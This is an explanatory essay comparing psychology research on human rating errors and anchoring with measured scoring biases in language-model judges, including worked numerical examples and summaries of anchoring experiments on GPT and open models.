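# Human anchoring and rating styles as a model for the scoring biases of language-model judges

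## How people and language models give ratings

People make predictable errors when they rate things with numbers. A number they have just seen can pull their next rating towards it. Some raters cluster their scores in the middle of the scale, others favour its ends, and two people with the same instructions can differ by a whole point in strictness. Psychologists have studied these errors for more than a century, because schools, armies and employers depend on ratings. Since early 2023, AI developers have given much of their rating work to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and the models' scores show some of the same errors. What people who run examinations know about training raters and correcting their scores might therefore help with models, but the comparison might also mislead, because a model can produce the same pattern as a human rater for an entirely different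 reason.

### The judge and its prompt

A judge is a language model prompted to score a text, an answer or an action. A rater is any person or judge that gives a score. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) divides the judge's prompt into a task description, the question with its answer, a rubric that describes what each score means, and sometimes a reference answer with its own score. The rubric in the paper's template has one line for each score from 1 to 5, and the judge must write feedback based strictly on those lines before giving a whole number. A prompt in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead ends with an instruction to give only the score, an integer between 0 and 9.

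Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubric to educational measurement. They sort rubrics by how finely each one divides the assessment: a single overall score, separate scores for several qualities, or a list of yes-or-no items. The type of rubric limits which errors can occur. Raters cannot cluster their scores in the middle of a yes-or-no item, and the score for one quality cannot influence the score for another if the rubric has only a single overall score.

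### From probabilities to a score

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. So when the judge reaches the place where the score belongs, it has not one score but a spread of them. Suppose the token "3" has probability 0.3, "4" has 0.5 and "5" has 0.2. The software can draw one of the three at random in those proportions, or take the likeliest, which is 4. It can also multiply each score by its probability and add up the results:

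0.3 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.9

A better answer might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same three scores. Its most likely score is again 4, but its weighted mean is 4.3.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four judges pick the better of two responses and compared the picks with known preferences. The weighted mean did better than the most likely token in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, the most likely token produced ties in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also found that written reasoning before the score narrows the score distribution. With scores rescaled to 0–1, GPT-4o's average standard deviation on one test set was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. They attribute this to the model committing to one line of argument and losing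 its initial uncertainty, so a narrow distribution after reasoning is weak evidence that the score is right.

Another way to estimate the mean is to ask the judge several times and average its scores. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, averaged eight scores per response in a test where the judge had to find the best of four responses. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 81.5%, and ties fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. Every tie counted as a mistake, so some of the gain must come from breaking ties.

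The weighted mean works only if each score is a single token, which may not be the case on a scale from 0 to 100. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that the judge's first token was nearly always a single digit, so software reading only that token would have recorded an 85 as an 8. The researchers forced the judge to return complete numbers instead, but these were mostly round. An odd distribution of scores can therefore come from the software around the judge.

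It can also come from the digits themselves. In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) asked five open models for a random whole number within the range of a scale. The models gave some numbers more often than others, and this bias varied with the model, the task and the range. Adjusting real scores to cancel the bias mostly improved agreement with human scores on three of four tasks, which suggests that part of the same bias is present when the models score actual texts. The adjustment did little on the fourth task, rating how helpful a chatbot's answers are.

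### What depends on the scores

Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, decide whether a new version is good enough to release, monitor systems already in use, and choose training data. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) is about filters used for that last purpose. A judge scores a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, a smaller model learns to imitate those scores, and developers remove pages below a cut-off, commonly 3. People who scored 100 pages by the same instructions gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than the judge's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot under rewording, so the gap on ordinary pages may well be smaller, but even half the measured gap would move many pages across the cut-off.

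Judges' scores also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. *Autorubric* (2026) includes a small case with 402 prompts and about seven yes-or-no criteria for each. After 25 training steps, the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, on prompts held back from training. Those counts come from the best of ten checkpoints, so they are slightly inflated. If the judge consistently makes the same error, this training pushes the model towards outputs that the error favours.

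### How a person arrives at a score

Wolfe (2005), in *Uncovering Rater's Cognitive Processing and Focus Using Think-Aloud Protocols*, summarised studies in which 36 trained raters spoke their thoughts aloud while scoring 24 school essays on a six-point scale. In his account, the rater forms a mental image of the essay while reading it and checks that image against particular criteria. The rater then compares it with a mental image of the rubric, picks the score that fits best, and often justifies the choice. Both images depend on the rater's own experience, so two raters can disagree about what the essay is like or what a 4 means. Thinking aloud captures only what raters can put into words, so it is better evidence of the order of the steps than of what determines the final score.

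Language-model judges can also be conveniently described as reading an answer, forming an impression and mapping it to a scale, and there is some evidence that the mapping itself can affect scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, the criteria and the judge fixed and changed only the numbers on the scale. They converted all scores to a range of 0 to 100 for comparison. On one set of difficult chatbot prompts, the average was 97.4 with a scale from 0 to 5 and 89.9 with a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Across twelve alternative scales, 14.2% of individual scores moved by more than 10 points. Rounding probably explains some of this, since whole numbers from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after conversion. The result shows that the same answer can get a different score when only the scale changes, but it does not prove that a judge first forms an impression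 and then converts it to a number.

Wolfe's human raters each scored about 200 essays within a week and remembered some of them. A language-model judge that receives each answer in a separate prompt keeps no record of earlier answers, so an earlier score can affect it only if someone includes that score in the prompt. People also often choose a score before justifying it, whereas Li and colleagues' template puts the feedback first.

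### Five answers and four distorted raters

Suppose five answers deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The table compares an accurate rater with four others.

| Rater | Scores for the five answers | Mean | Correlation with deserved scores | Answers scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Severe | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.20 | 0.97 | 2 |
| Central tendency | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 0.89 | 4 |
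| Extreme style | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Pulled towards 2 | 1.25, 2, 2.75, 3.5, 4.25 | 2.75 | 1.00 | 2 |

Severity is how far a rater's scores fall below a reference for the same work, and leniency is how far they rise above it. For example, a severe rater might score every answer one point below the reference, unless the reference is already the lowest score on the scale. Central tendency means scoring weak work too high and strong work too low. An extreme response style is a habit of favouring the ends of the scale whatever the question. An anchor is a number shown before a judgment that may pull the judgment towards it. The anchoring index measures how far the judgment moves, as a fraction of the distance to the anchor. If a rater sees a score of 2 before judging each answer and moves a quarter of the way towards it, the index is 0.25.

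Researchers often check a judge by correlating its scores with human ones. Every rater in this example would pass that check. Correlation doesn't change when a rater adds a constant to every score or stretches or squeezes the scores uniformly, so the anchored rater gets a perfect 1.00 despite marking the best answer down by three quarters of a point. The severe rater misses 1.00 only because the scale has no 0 for the worst answer.

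Whether the hidden errors matter depends on how the ratings are used. For ranking, the anchored rater is as good as the accurate one. With a cut-off at 3, the extreme rater keeps exactly the right answers, the severe and anchored raters each reject one good answer, and the central-tendency rater accepts a poor one. The extreme rater is less suitable as a source of rewards, because it gives an answer worth 4 the same reward as one worth 5. The anchored rater's order is perfect only if the anchor stays the same. If the anchor changed, an answer worth 3 that follows a 5 would get 3.5, while an answer worth 4 that follows a 1 would get 3.25.

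Language-model judges can rank items much as people do and still score them differently. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about the hatefulness of each of nearly 6,000 social media comments. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which separates a rater's severity from the quality of the thing rated. The comment order based on the models' ratings correlated at 0.916 with the order based on people's ratings. Yet the models differed from people in severity and in how they used the answer options, and it took stronger content for them to rate a comment as violent or as calling for genocide.

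Language-model judges can differ in how they score the same work. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored the same set of mathematical solutions from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while the Qwen3 models scored nearly everything close to 10. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges scored the same outputs, and the spread between judges was two to four times the spread of one judge over ten runs. Averaging repeated runs of a single judge would not remove such differences.

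### Old names for the errors

The terms come from several fields. "Anchor" comes from psychophysics, the study of how people judge physical magnitudes such as weight and brightness. Survey researchers developed the idea of response styles and the indices that measure them. The other terms come from work on rating errors, and *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) traces their history. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo, in which an overall impression of a person influences the ratings of separate traits. For example, a well-written answer might get a 5 for accuracy as well as for style, even though its facts are wrong. The term "lenient" followed in 1929 and "severe" in 1931.

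Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from the mid-1970s and found four ways of calculating halo and three of calculating leniency. The most popular test for leniency compared a rater's average with the midpoint of the scale. By that test, the accurate rater in the table would count as lenient if all five answers deserved a 4 or a 5. A study of people and a study of language models can therefore both report leniency but have measured different things.

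### Symptom, cause and remedy

For each distortion, researchers need to ask separately whether the model shows the same symptom as human raters, whether the symptom has the same cause, and whether the same remedy works. The model's scores for work of known quality can show whether it has the symptom. Finding the cause is harder and requires experiments that change one part of the prompt at a time, or an examination of the model's internal workings. The remedy needs its own test, which compares the model's scores before and after the remedy is applied.

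A person and a language model can give the same ratings for different reasons. A person might rate five texts 2, 3, 3, 3, 4. An account from 1922 attributed this habit to fear of making distinctions, and a supervisor might address it by assuring the rater that harsh scores will bring no trouble. A language-model judge could give the same scores because it is likely to output the token "3" regardless of the text. Reassurance has no obvious bearing on this cause, but adding it changes the prompt, which sometimes changes the scores.

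The same correction can work for people and models even if their biases have different causes. When a rater is consistently too severe, adding a point to each score corrects most of them, whether the rater is a strict teacher or a model, but it cannot separate two answers that both received a 1. Training with scored examples is less likely to carry over unchanged from people to models. A person who has studied a set of scored essays still remembers them the next day, whereas the same essays affect a model judge only while they are in its prompt, unless someone retrains the model.

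## Anchoring in human estimates

Most experiments on anchoring ask people to estimate facts, such as the length of a river, rather than to rate someone's work. Facts have right answers, and it is easy to find some that people know only vaguely. In the best-known experiment, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked each participant whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. The participant then estimated the percentage. According to the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment*, the median estimate was 45% among people who saw the wheel stop at 65 and 25% among those who saw it stop at 10. The spin contained no information about Africa, so the two groups should have given the same answer.

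### Higher or lower, then how much

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this procedure into a way to measure anchoring. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without seeing an anchor. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates become the low and high anchors, so each anchor is a number that some people would have given unprompted. New participants decide whether the true value is higher or lower than the anchor, then make their own estimate. In one example cited in *What Have I Just Done?*, participants judged whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than an anchor of 70 or 2,000 miles. Because the anchors are at the same percentiles for every question, researchers can pool results for rivers, dates and prices.

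Suppose the median estimate is 60 after an anchor of 100, and 30 after an anchor of 20. The estimates are 30 apart and the anchors are 80 apart, so the anchoring index is 30/80 = 0.375. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is 20/55, or about 0.36.

The index depends heavily on the choice of anchors. If the high anchor in the example were 500 and the median rose only to 70, the index would drop to 40/480, or 0.08, even though the anchors moved the answers further than before. For this reason, many researchers instead report a standardised effect size (*d* or *g*), which is the difference between the average answers of the high-anchor and low-anchor groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual answers.

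A third measure, used in *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022), scores a single answer by dividing the distance from the anchor to the answer by the distance from the anchor to the truth. If the truth is 5 and someone who sees an anchor of 6 answers 5.1, the score is 0.9, because the answer is nine tenths of the way from the anchor to the truth.

### Numbers that nobody asks about

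In everyday life people rarely compare a random number with the thing they are about to estimate, so *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) tested whether a number can act as an anchor without that comparison. In the first study, students drew a supposedly random number from a bag, but it was always 1,930. Some compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations and others with the number of doctors in the local phone book. They all then estimated the number of countries, which was 159 at the time. In both groups, the anchor raised the estimates of students who knew little about the subject but did not affect those who knew more.

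The second study had 549 students. All except a control group copied an ID number between 1928 and 1935 from a sticky note, and everyone then estimated how many doctors the phone book listed. The researchers varied how closely the students had to look at the ID number. The effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.16 for students who only noted the colour of the ink, 0.29 for those who checked whether the ID number was above 1920 or 1940, and 0.48 for those who compared it with the number of doctors. Explicit comparison therefore had the largest effect even in the study that did most to establish incidental anchoring.

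In the anchored groups, 79% of students said that the identification number had not affected their answer, yet their average estimate of the number of doctors was 322, against 221 for students who had seen no number. In a later study, Wilson and colleagues asked one group for an estimate, explained anchoring to them, and let them revise it. The students lowered their average from 745, but they could not tell how far to correct, and it stayed well above that of the group without an anchor.

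### Four explanations

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich developed this idea for anchors that people supply themselves. When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, many people think of 100°C and know that the answer must be lower. If anything between 65°C and 85°C seems plausible to them, they stop at 85°C. They would have stopped at 65°C if they had started from below. But anchors also affect estimates when they are plausible to begin with, which is a difficulty for this explanation. In an experiment on house prices, the anchors for a house listed at $74,900 ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. The estimates followed the anchors even though nobody needed to move away from any of these figures.

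In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler (1997) used the house prices to argue for a different mechanism, selective recall. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer than 3,000 miles, a person imagines that it is about that long and looks for facts that fit, such as the distance from the north to the south of the United States. With an anchor of 200 miles, recalling the length of Louisiana is enough to answer the question. The recalled facts are still fresh when the person estimates the river's length, and they pull the estimate towards the anchor.

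To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked 32 students whether a landmark was larger or smaller than a given figure, for example whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 metres. Half then estimated the same dimension, and half estimated a different one, such as the gate's width. The high and low anchors produced answers 1.75 standard deviations apart when the dimension was the same, but only 0.24 apart when it was different. If the bare number had been responsible, the two gaps should have been about equal. Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these gaps are very rough.

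Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor distorts the response scale, changing what the numbers seem to mean while the person's idea of the object stays the same. After someone has thought about a thing that weighs 15 pounds, 1,000 pounds sounds heavier, so they choose a smaller number for the same mental picture of a giraffe. The theory is attractive for ratings, where numbers have little meaning apart from the scale. But if distortion were the cause, the most recent number should have the most influence. In *Anchoring without Scale Distortion*, the value considered immediately before the estimate had little effect, while anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions about other values on the same scale.

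The fourth explanation is that anchoring results from a sensible limit on mental effort. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The Anchoring Bias Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, keep the idea of adjustment but argue that people stop when the expected improvement no longer justifies the time and effort of further thought. As a simplified example, suppose a person's knowledge points to 40, the anchor is 100, and each step of thought halves the remaining distance. The first step removes 30, the second 15 and the third 7.5. If a step is worthwhile only when it removes at least 10, the person stops after two steps and answers 55. An anchor of 160 also leads to 55, after three steps. If a prize makes it worthwhile to take steps that remove as little as 5, the person who starts at 100 takes a third step and answers 47.5.

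The table sets out what the simplest version of each explanation implies.

| Explanation | More extreme anchor | More confident knowledge | Reward for accuracy | Less relevant number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | No extra pull once the anchor is implausible | Less pull, because fewer values seem plausible | Less pull if the person knows which way to move | Same pull if the person still starts from it |
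| Selective recall | Little extra pull, because few facts fit an absurd number | Less pull, and none if the person remembers the answer | Little change | Much less pull if it concerns another attribute |
| Scale distortion | More pull, because the scale seems more distorted | Less pull if the person remembers the answer as a number | Little change | Same pull on the same scale, none on another |
| Rational economy | Pull grows and then levels off | Less pull | Less pull | Less pull if the number is clearly not a clue |

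All four explanations imply that confidence reduces anchoring, so evidence that it does cannot distinguish between them. Confidence doesn't always reduce anchoring, though. In *What Have I Just Done?*, anchors influenced people's judgments of their own recent behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's.

Extreme anchors are a better test of the competing explanations. In experiments reviewed by Lieder and colleagues, anchors further from the truth pulled estimates more, but making an already unrealistic anchor more extreme added less. The rational account fits this pattern best, though plain adjustment fits almost as well. Strack and Mussweiler found that absurd anchors, such as a length of 900 metres for a whale, moved estimates at least as much as plausible ones, but that people took longer to make an estimate after an absurd anchor. They suggest that people can reject an absurd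 number without using any knowledge of the particular thing they are judging, so they have no useful facts in mind when they make their estimate. Selective recall therefore explains anchoring by plausible numbers much better than anchoring by absurd ones.

Studies disagree on whether rewarding accuracy reduces anchoring. Wilson and colleagues offered a dinner for two to the student with the most accurate answer, and the prize did not change the anchor's effect. Lieder and colleagues cite later experiments in which motivation to be accurate reduced anchoring, but only when people knew in which direction to adjust. That would explain why the prize made no difference, because someone who has no idea how many doctors there are cannot know whether to go up or down. In two experiments published separately, Lieder and colleagues found that people adjusted less when taking time was penalized and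 more when errors were penalized, whether the anchor came from the experimenter or from themselves.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), however, tested the effect of time directly in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. In four studies with 898 people, they found no sign that giving people less time brought their estimates closer to the anchor. They recommend discarding the current version of the adjustment model. The result is also a problem for the rational account, which likewise implies that hurried people adjust less. Selective recall is in doubt too, since Röseler, Weber and colleagues list failed replications of one of its key results. They conclude that no theory of anchoring is generally accepted. Perhaps no single theory will be, because a listing price, a spin of a wheel and a half-remembered boiling point may affect estimates in different ways.

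### How well the effect has held up

Anchoring with an explicit comparison is one of the more dependable findings in psychology. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effect sizes and reports an average of *g* = 0.825, which means that an average person in the high-anchor group gives a larger estimate than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. However, about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average does not reliably predict the effect in any particular situation.

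According to the same meta-analysis, effects were smaller or absent when the number was random, came from a different dimension or appeared only incidentally. They were also smaller when researchers paid for accuracy. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, included a new experiment with 1,968 people and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The experiment confirmed that numbers from other dimensions have less effect and that knowledge reduces anchoring, but it did not confirm that rewards do. The smaller effects in older studies that paid for accuracy may reflect some other difference between those studies and the rest.

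Röseler, Weber and colleagues collected raw data from 96 studies, some never published, covering 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people. Anchoring was no weaker in the unpublished studies than in the published ones, and no weaker in studies that had registered their plans in advance. This is good evidence that selective publication did not create the effect. The size of the effect still depends on what people are judging. *Anchoring in Economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than early reports had suggested.

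The evidence for incidental anchors is much weaker. An influential 2008 study suggested that people would pay more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) used the same method in three studies and found no significant effect, although the usual two-step design worked well. FORRT's *Incidental Environmental Anchors*, an entry in a public record of replications, also lists a test from the large international project Many Labs 2, which found an effect of *d* = 0.04, indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.30 in the original study. Shanks and colleagues conclude that a number acts as an anchor only if a person explicitly thinks about it. Wilson and colleagues' results are compatible with a milder claim, that an anchor's effect grows with attention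 and is negligible for a number seen only in passing. Raters therefore have little reason to worry about page numbers or candidate numbers, but seeing another person's score for the same work is a serious concern.

There may be no distinct group of raters who are especially prone to anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) examined 41 studies in which the same people answered several anchored questions. How strongly an anchor affected a person's answer to one question barely predicted how strongly it affected their answer to another, with an average correlation of 0.126. An examination board could not use a short test to screen out anchor-prone markers, because the test would mostly measure chance.

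### When a rater sees someone else's number

Courts offer a close parallel to marking, because a trial judge has to turn a complex case into a number and often hears another person's number first. Professional experience does not make people immune to anchoring. The textbook chapter *Anchoring Effect* describes an experiment in which trial judges read that the prosecutor had demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Sentences were almost 8 months longer after the higher demand, which gives an index of about 0.36, similar to the wheel of fortune result. *Anchoring Effects Might Have Undesirable Consequences*, a summary from Palo Alto University, describes a meta-analysis of legal decisions that found an average effect of *d* = 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one, with some signs of publication bias.

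A second marker who sees the first marker's score is in a similar position. But while a prosecutor wants a particular outcome, the first marker has tried to judge the same work by the same rubric. The first marker's score is therefore evidence, and it can be reasonable to move towards it.

How much this helps depends on how noisy the marks are. Suppose two markers are right on average, but each makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The second marker sees the first mark and moves part of the way towards it. In the table, "typical error" is the standard deviation of the resulting errors, in points.

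| Second marker's movement towards the first mark | Typical error of the second mark | Typical error of the average of both marks | Correlation between the two markers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Half of the way | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

If only the second mark counts, seeing the first one clearly helps, because a second marker who moves halfway towards it is in effect averaging two opinions. But if the school averages the two marks afterwards, it does better to keep the markers apart, because the first marker's errors would otherwise count twice. The last column shows that the two markers also seem to agree more. Someone checking the quality of the marking could mistake this for accuracy when the second marker has copied some of the first's errors. The benefit also shrinks if the first marker is biased. When the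 first marker is a point too severe on every essay, a second marker who moves halfway ends up half a point too severe, and averaging over more essays does not remove that bias.

It also matters whether people make their own estimate before they see someone else's. In advice-taking experiments they do, and then they revise it. Röseler and colleagues (2024) keep these experiments apart from anchoring, since a person's first estimate can act as a second anchor that competes with the advice. People are also fairly consistent in how far they move towards advice, but not in how susceptible they are to anchors. A second marker who writes down a score before opening the first marker's report is taking advice, and the school can compare that score with the final one to see how far the advice moved it. If the marker sees the first score before choosing their own, nobody can tell what the independent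 score would have been.

### The item before

Raters also score many items in a row, so when they choose a score they have just thought about another number, their previous score. Petrov and Anderson (2005), in *The Dynamics of Scaling*, built a computer model of how people sort magnitudes into numbered categories. For each new item, the model retrieves a reference point from memory, favouring similar or recent ones, and then corrects the response for the difference between the item and the reference point. Because recent items come to mind more easily, the response to one item depends partly on those before it. These sequence effects follow from ordinary memory, even when the rater is careful.

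The starting point of a session can shift all the ratings that follow. Wilson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people ranked environmental issues by importance and then rated them. Those who began ranking with the most important issue rated every issue higher than those who began with the least important. The order had a similar effect on the environmental ratings even when people had instead ranked the qualities they wanted in a marriage partner. Someone who saw only the final ratings would have thought that the people who started with the most important item were lenient raters.

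The blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* cites evidence from outside the laboratory that the price of one car at auction shifted the price of the next, with an effect of about *d* = 0.2. This effect is small compared with those in the two-step experiments, and some of it may be reasonable, since bidders can learn something about that day's demand from the last price.

The previous item can also push a judgment away from it. In another of Strack and Mussweiler's studies, students compared the winter temperature in the Antarctic with a high or low figure, then estimated the temperature in either the Antarctic or Hawaii. Another pair of questions used the birth years of Aristotle and Kant. Estimates moved towards the anchor as usual when both questions were about the same thing. When the questions were about different things, the high anchor led to lower estimates than the low one,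 by 0.68 standard deviations, though again with only eight students in each group. If the same holds for marking, an excellent essay could raise the score of a similar essay that follows it and lower the score of a much weaker one. Averaged over many essays, the two effects could cancel out and make the marker appear unaffected by order.

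## Tests of anchoring in models' numeric estimates

Anchoring experiments are easier to run on language models than on people. A model can estimate the length of the Mississippi after a low anchor, then start afresh with a high one in a new conversation, which a person cannot do. However, the model may have read the right answer, or a description of the experiment, during training. Published results range from no anchoring to answers that copy the anchor. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, and some comes from the questions and the scoring.

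### The first tests on GPT models

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They expected it to have learned the answers to the usual questions, so they asked for something it could only estimate, the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols such as "#" and "%". The prompt was a fragment of computer code. In the simplest version, one line set a variable equal to the anchor, and the question about the string's length came on the next line. Low anchors ranged from 10 to 29 and high anchors from 71 to 90, with 840 queries for each version of the prompt.

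Shaki and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 showed no anchoring, although an earlier study had reported some. GPT-3's average estimate was 41.5 after low anchors and 41.3 after high ones. In another version, where the code first gave the length of a different string, the average was 45.8 after a short string and 42.0 after a long one. This is a small shift away from the anchor, with an anchoring index of about −0.06.

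This is weak evidence against a human-like anchoring effect in GPT-3, because the model was not asked to compare the string with the anchor. Merely seeing a number has little effect on people's estimates either. Also, an unrelated variable in ordinary code doesn't affect the length of a string, and a model trained on a lot of code has presumably learned this.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found strong anchoring effects in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They took 62 questions from a study in which people played a game of forecasting things like share prices and the weather. Each question had three versions, all with one hint, and two of them added a second hint with a low or a high number. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The first hint gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the second was an expert's prediction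 of either 60°F or 76°F. Over 30 runs with each prediction, GPT-4's average answers were 12.7 degrees apart, which gives an anchoring index of about 0.8.

On the 54 questions where the first hint was relevant, Lou and Sun compared the three models' answers after a low and a high second hint, making 162 comparisons. The higher hint led to a lower answer in only 11 of them, nine of which came from GPT-3.5, the weakest model. When the first hint was irrelevant, the answers varied so much that no consistent effect appeared. GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the human players.

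That average combines very different results for factual hints and experts' predictions. Dividing the shifts in Lou and Sun's tables by the gaps between the hints gives GPT-4 a median index of about 0.2 for facts, such as last week's lowest and highest share price, and about 0.9 for predictions. On two of the twelve questions with predictions, the estimates from both GPT-4 and GPT-4o shifted by exactly the gap between the hints. The human players also responded more to predictions than to facts.

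Both kinds of hint can be informative, though, unlike an arbitrary number. Last week's share price is evidence about next week's, and an expert's forecast can be worth following, just as a second marker can learn from the first marker's score. Still, GPT-4 usually relied almost entirely on the expert's forecast, even though it also had a relevant fact. The control prompts also influenced the answers. With only the first hint, GPT-4 answered the Ottawa question with 68°F in all 30 runs, so it was probably just repeating last week's temperature.

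Lou and Sun then tried to reduce the effect of the predictions on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They told the models to reason step by step, to state general principles first, to ignore the prediction, or to review their answer. None of these instructions worked reliably. GPT-4o's answers to the Ottawa question were 15.3 degrees apart without these instructions and 15.6 degrees apart with the instruction to ignore the prediction. Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once worked better. On eight of the twelve questions, the predictions lay on either side of the control answer, and GPT-4 gave almost exactly that answer. But the effects of two opposite predictions cancel only if they are equally strong, and choosing such a pair is hard without already having a good idea of the answer.

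### SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 questions. Sixty of them follow the two-step procedure used in studies of people. One asks whether the amount of water the world's avocado farms use in a year is higher or lower than an anchor of 3.65 or 10.85 billion cubic metres. The model answers "Higher" or "Lower" and is then asked for the amount. The other 40 questions follow a sentence with an irrelevant number. For instance, a prompt might mention 514 notifications on your phone, then ask by how many centimetres the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, drafted the questions. Human annotators kept those that models were unlikely to have learned the answers to and looked up the true values.

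The researchers collected 100 answers per question and condition from each of eleven models, except that one expensive model gave only 30 for each two-step question. They counted a two-step question as anchored if its index was above 0.4 and the high and low groups differed by a statistically significant amount. They counted an irrelevant-number question as anchored if the extra sentence changed the answer significantly and by more than 20% on average. The table shows results for nine of the models.

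| Model | Mean index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% | 61% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% | 37% |
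| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% | 22% |

Huang and colleagues put the usual human index at about 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most of the models are at least as strongly anchored as people. Yet five of the eleven average below 0.4, including GPT-4o and both reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Larger models were generally less anchored than small ones. It is less clear that reasoning helps, because DeepSeek-R1 was anchored on 19 of the 60 two-step questions, close to GPT-4o's 22.

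The 61% at the top of the range comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model that often failed to give a usable answer. The researchers dropped any question with fewer than 30 usable answers, and the model's percentages add up only if two of its 60 two-step questions were kept. Its overall figure therefore comes almost entirely from the tests with irrelevant numbers.

The scoring makes the comparison with people less direct than it looks. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of each index, so a shift away from the anchor counts as much as a shift towards it. Suppose a model's indices on four questions are 0.6, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.4. Their average is 0.1, which is very weak anchoring, but the average of their absolute values is 0.35, slightly above GPT-4o's figure. Even random variation produces a positive average, since no absolute value can be negative. The researchers also recorded any index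 above 1 as 1, which lowers the averages of the most erratic models.

The cut-off of 0.4 also has odd consequences. Raising a model's index from 0.39 to 0.41 on every question could raise its share of anchored questions from 0% to 100%. The original wheel of fortune experiment, with an index of about 0.36, would not count as anchoring.

For the irrelevant numbers, the score does not depend on which way the estimate moves. If the mention of 514 notifications lowered the estimate for the Eiffel Tower from 15 centimetres to 10, that would count as anchoring even though the answer moved away from 514. This may be why the smallest models look so susceptible to irrelevant numbers. Any extra sentence can change a weak model's answer, and the test cannot distinguish such a change from a pull towards the number.

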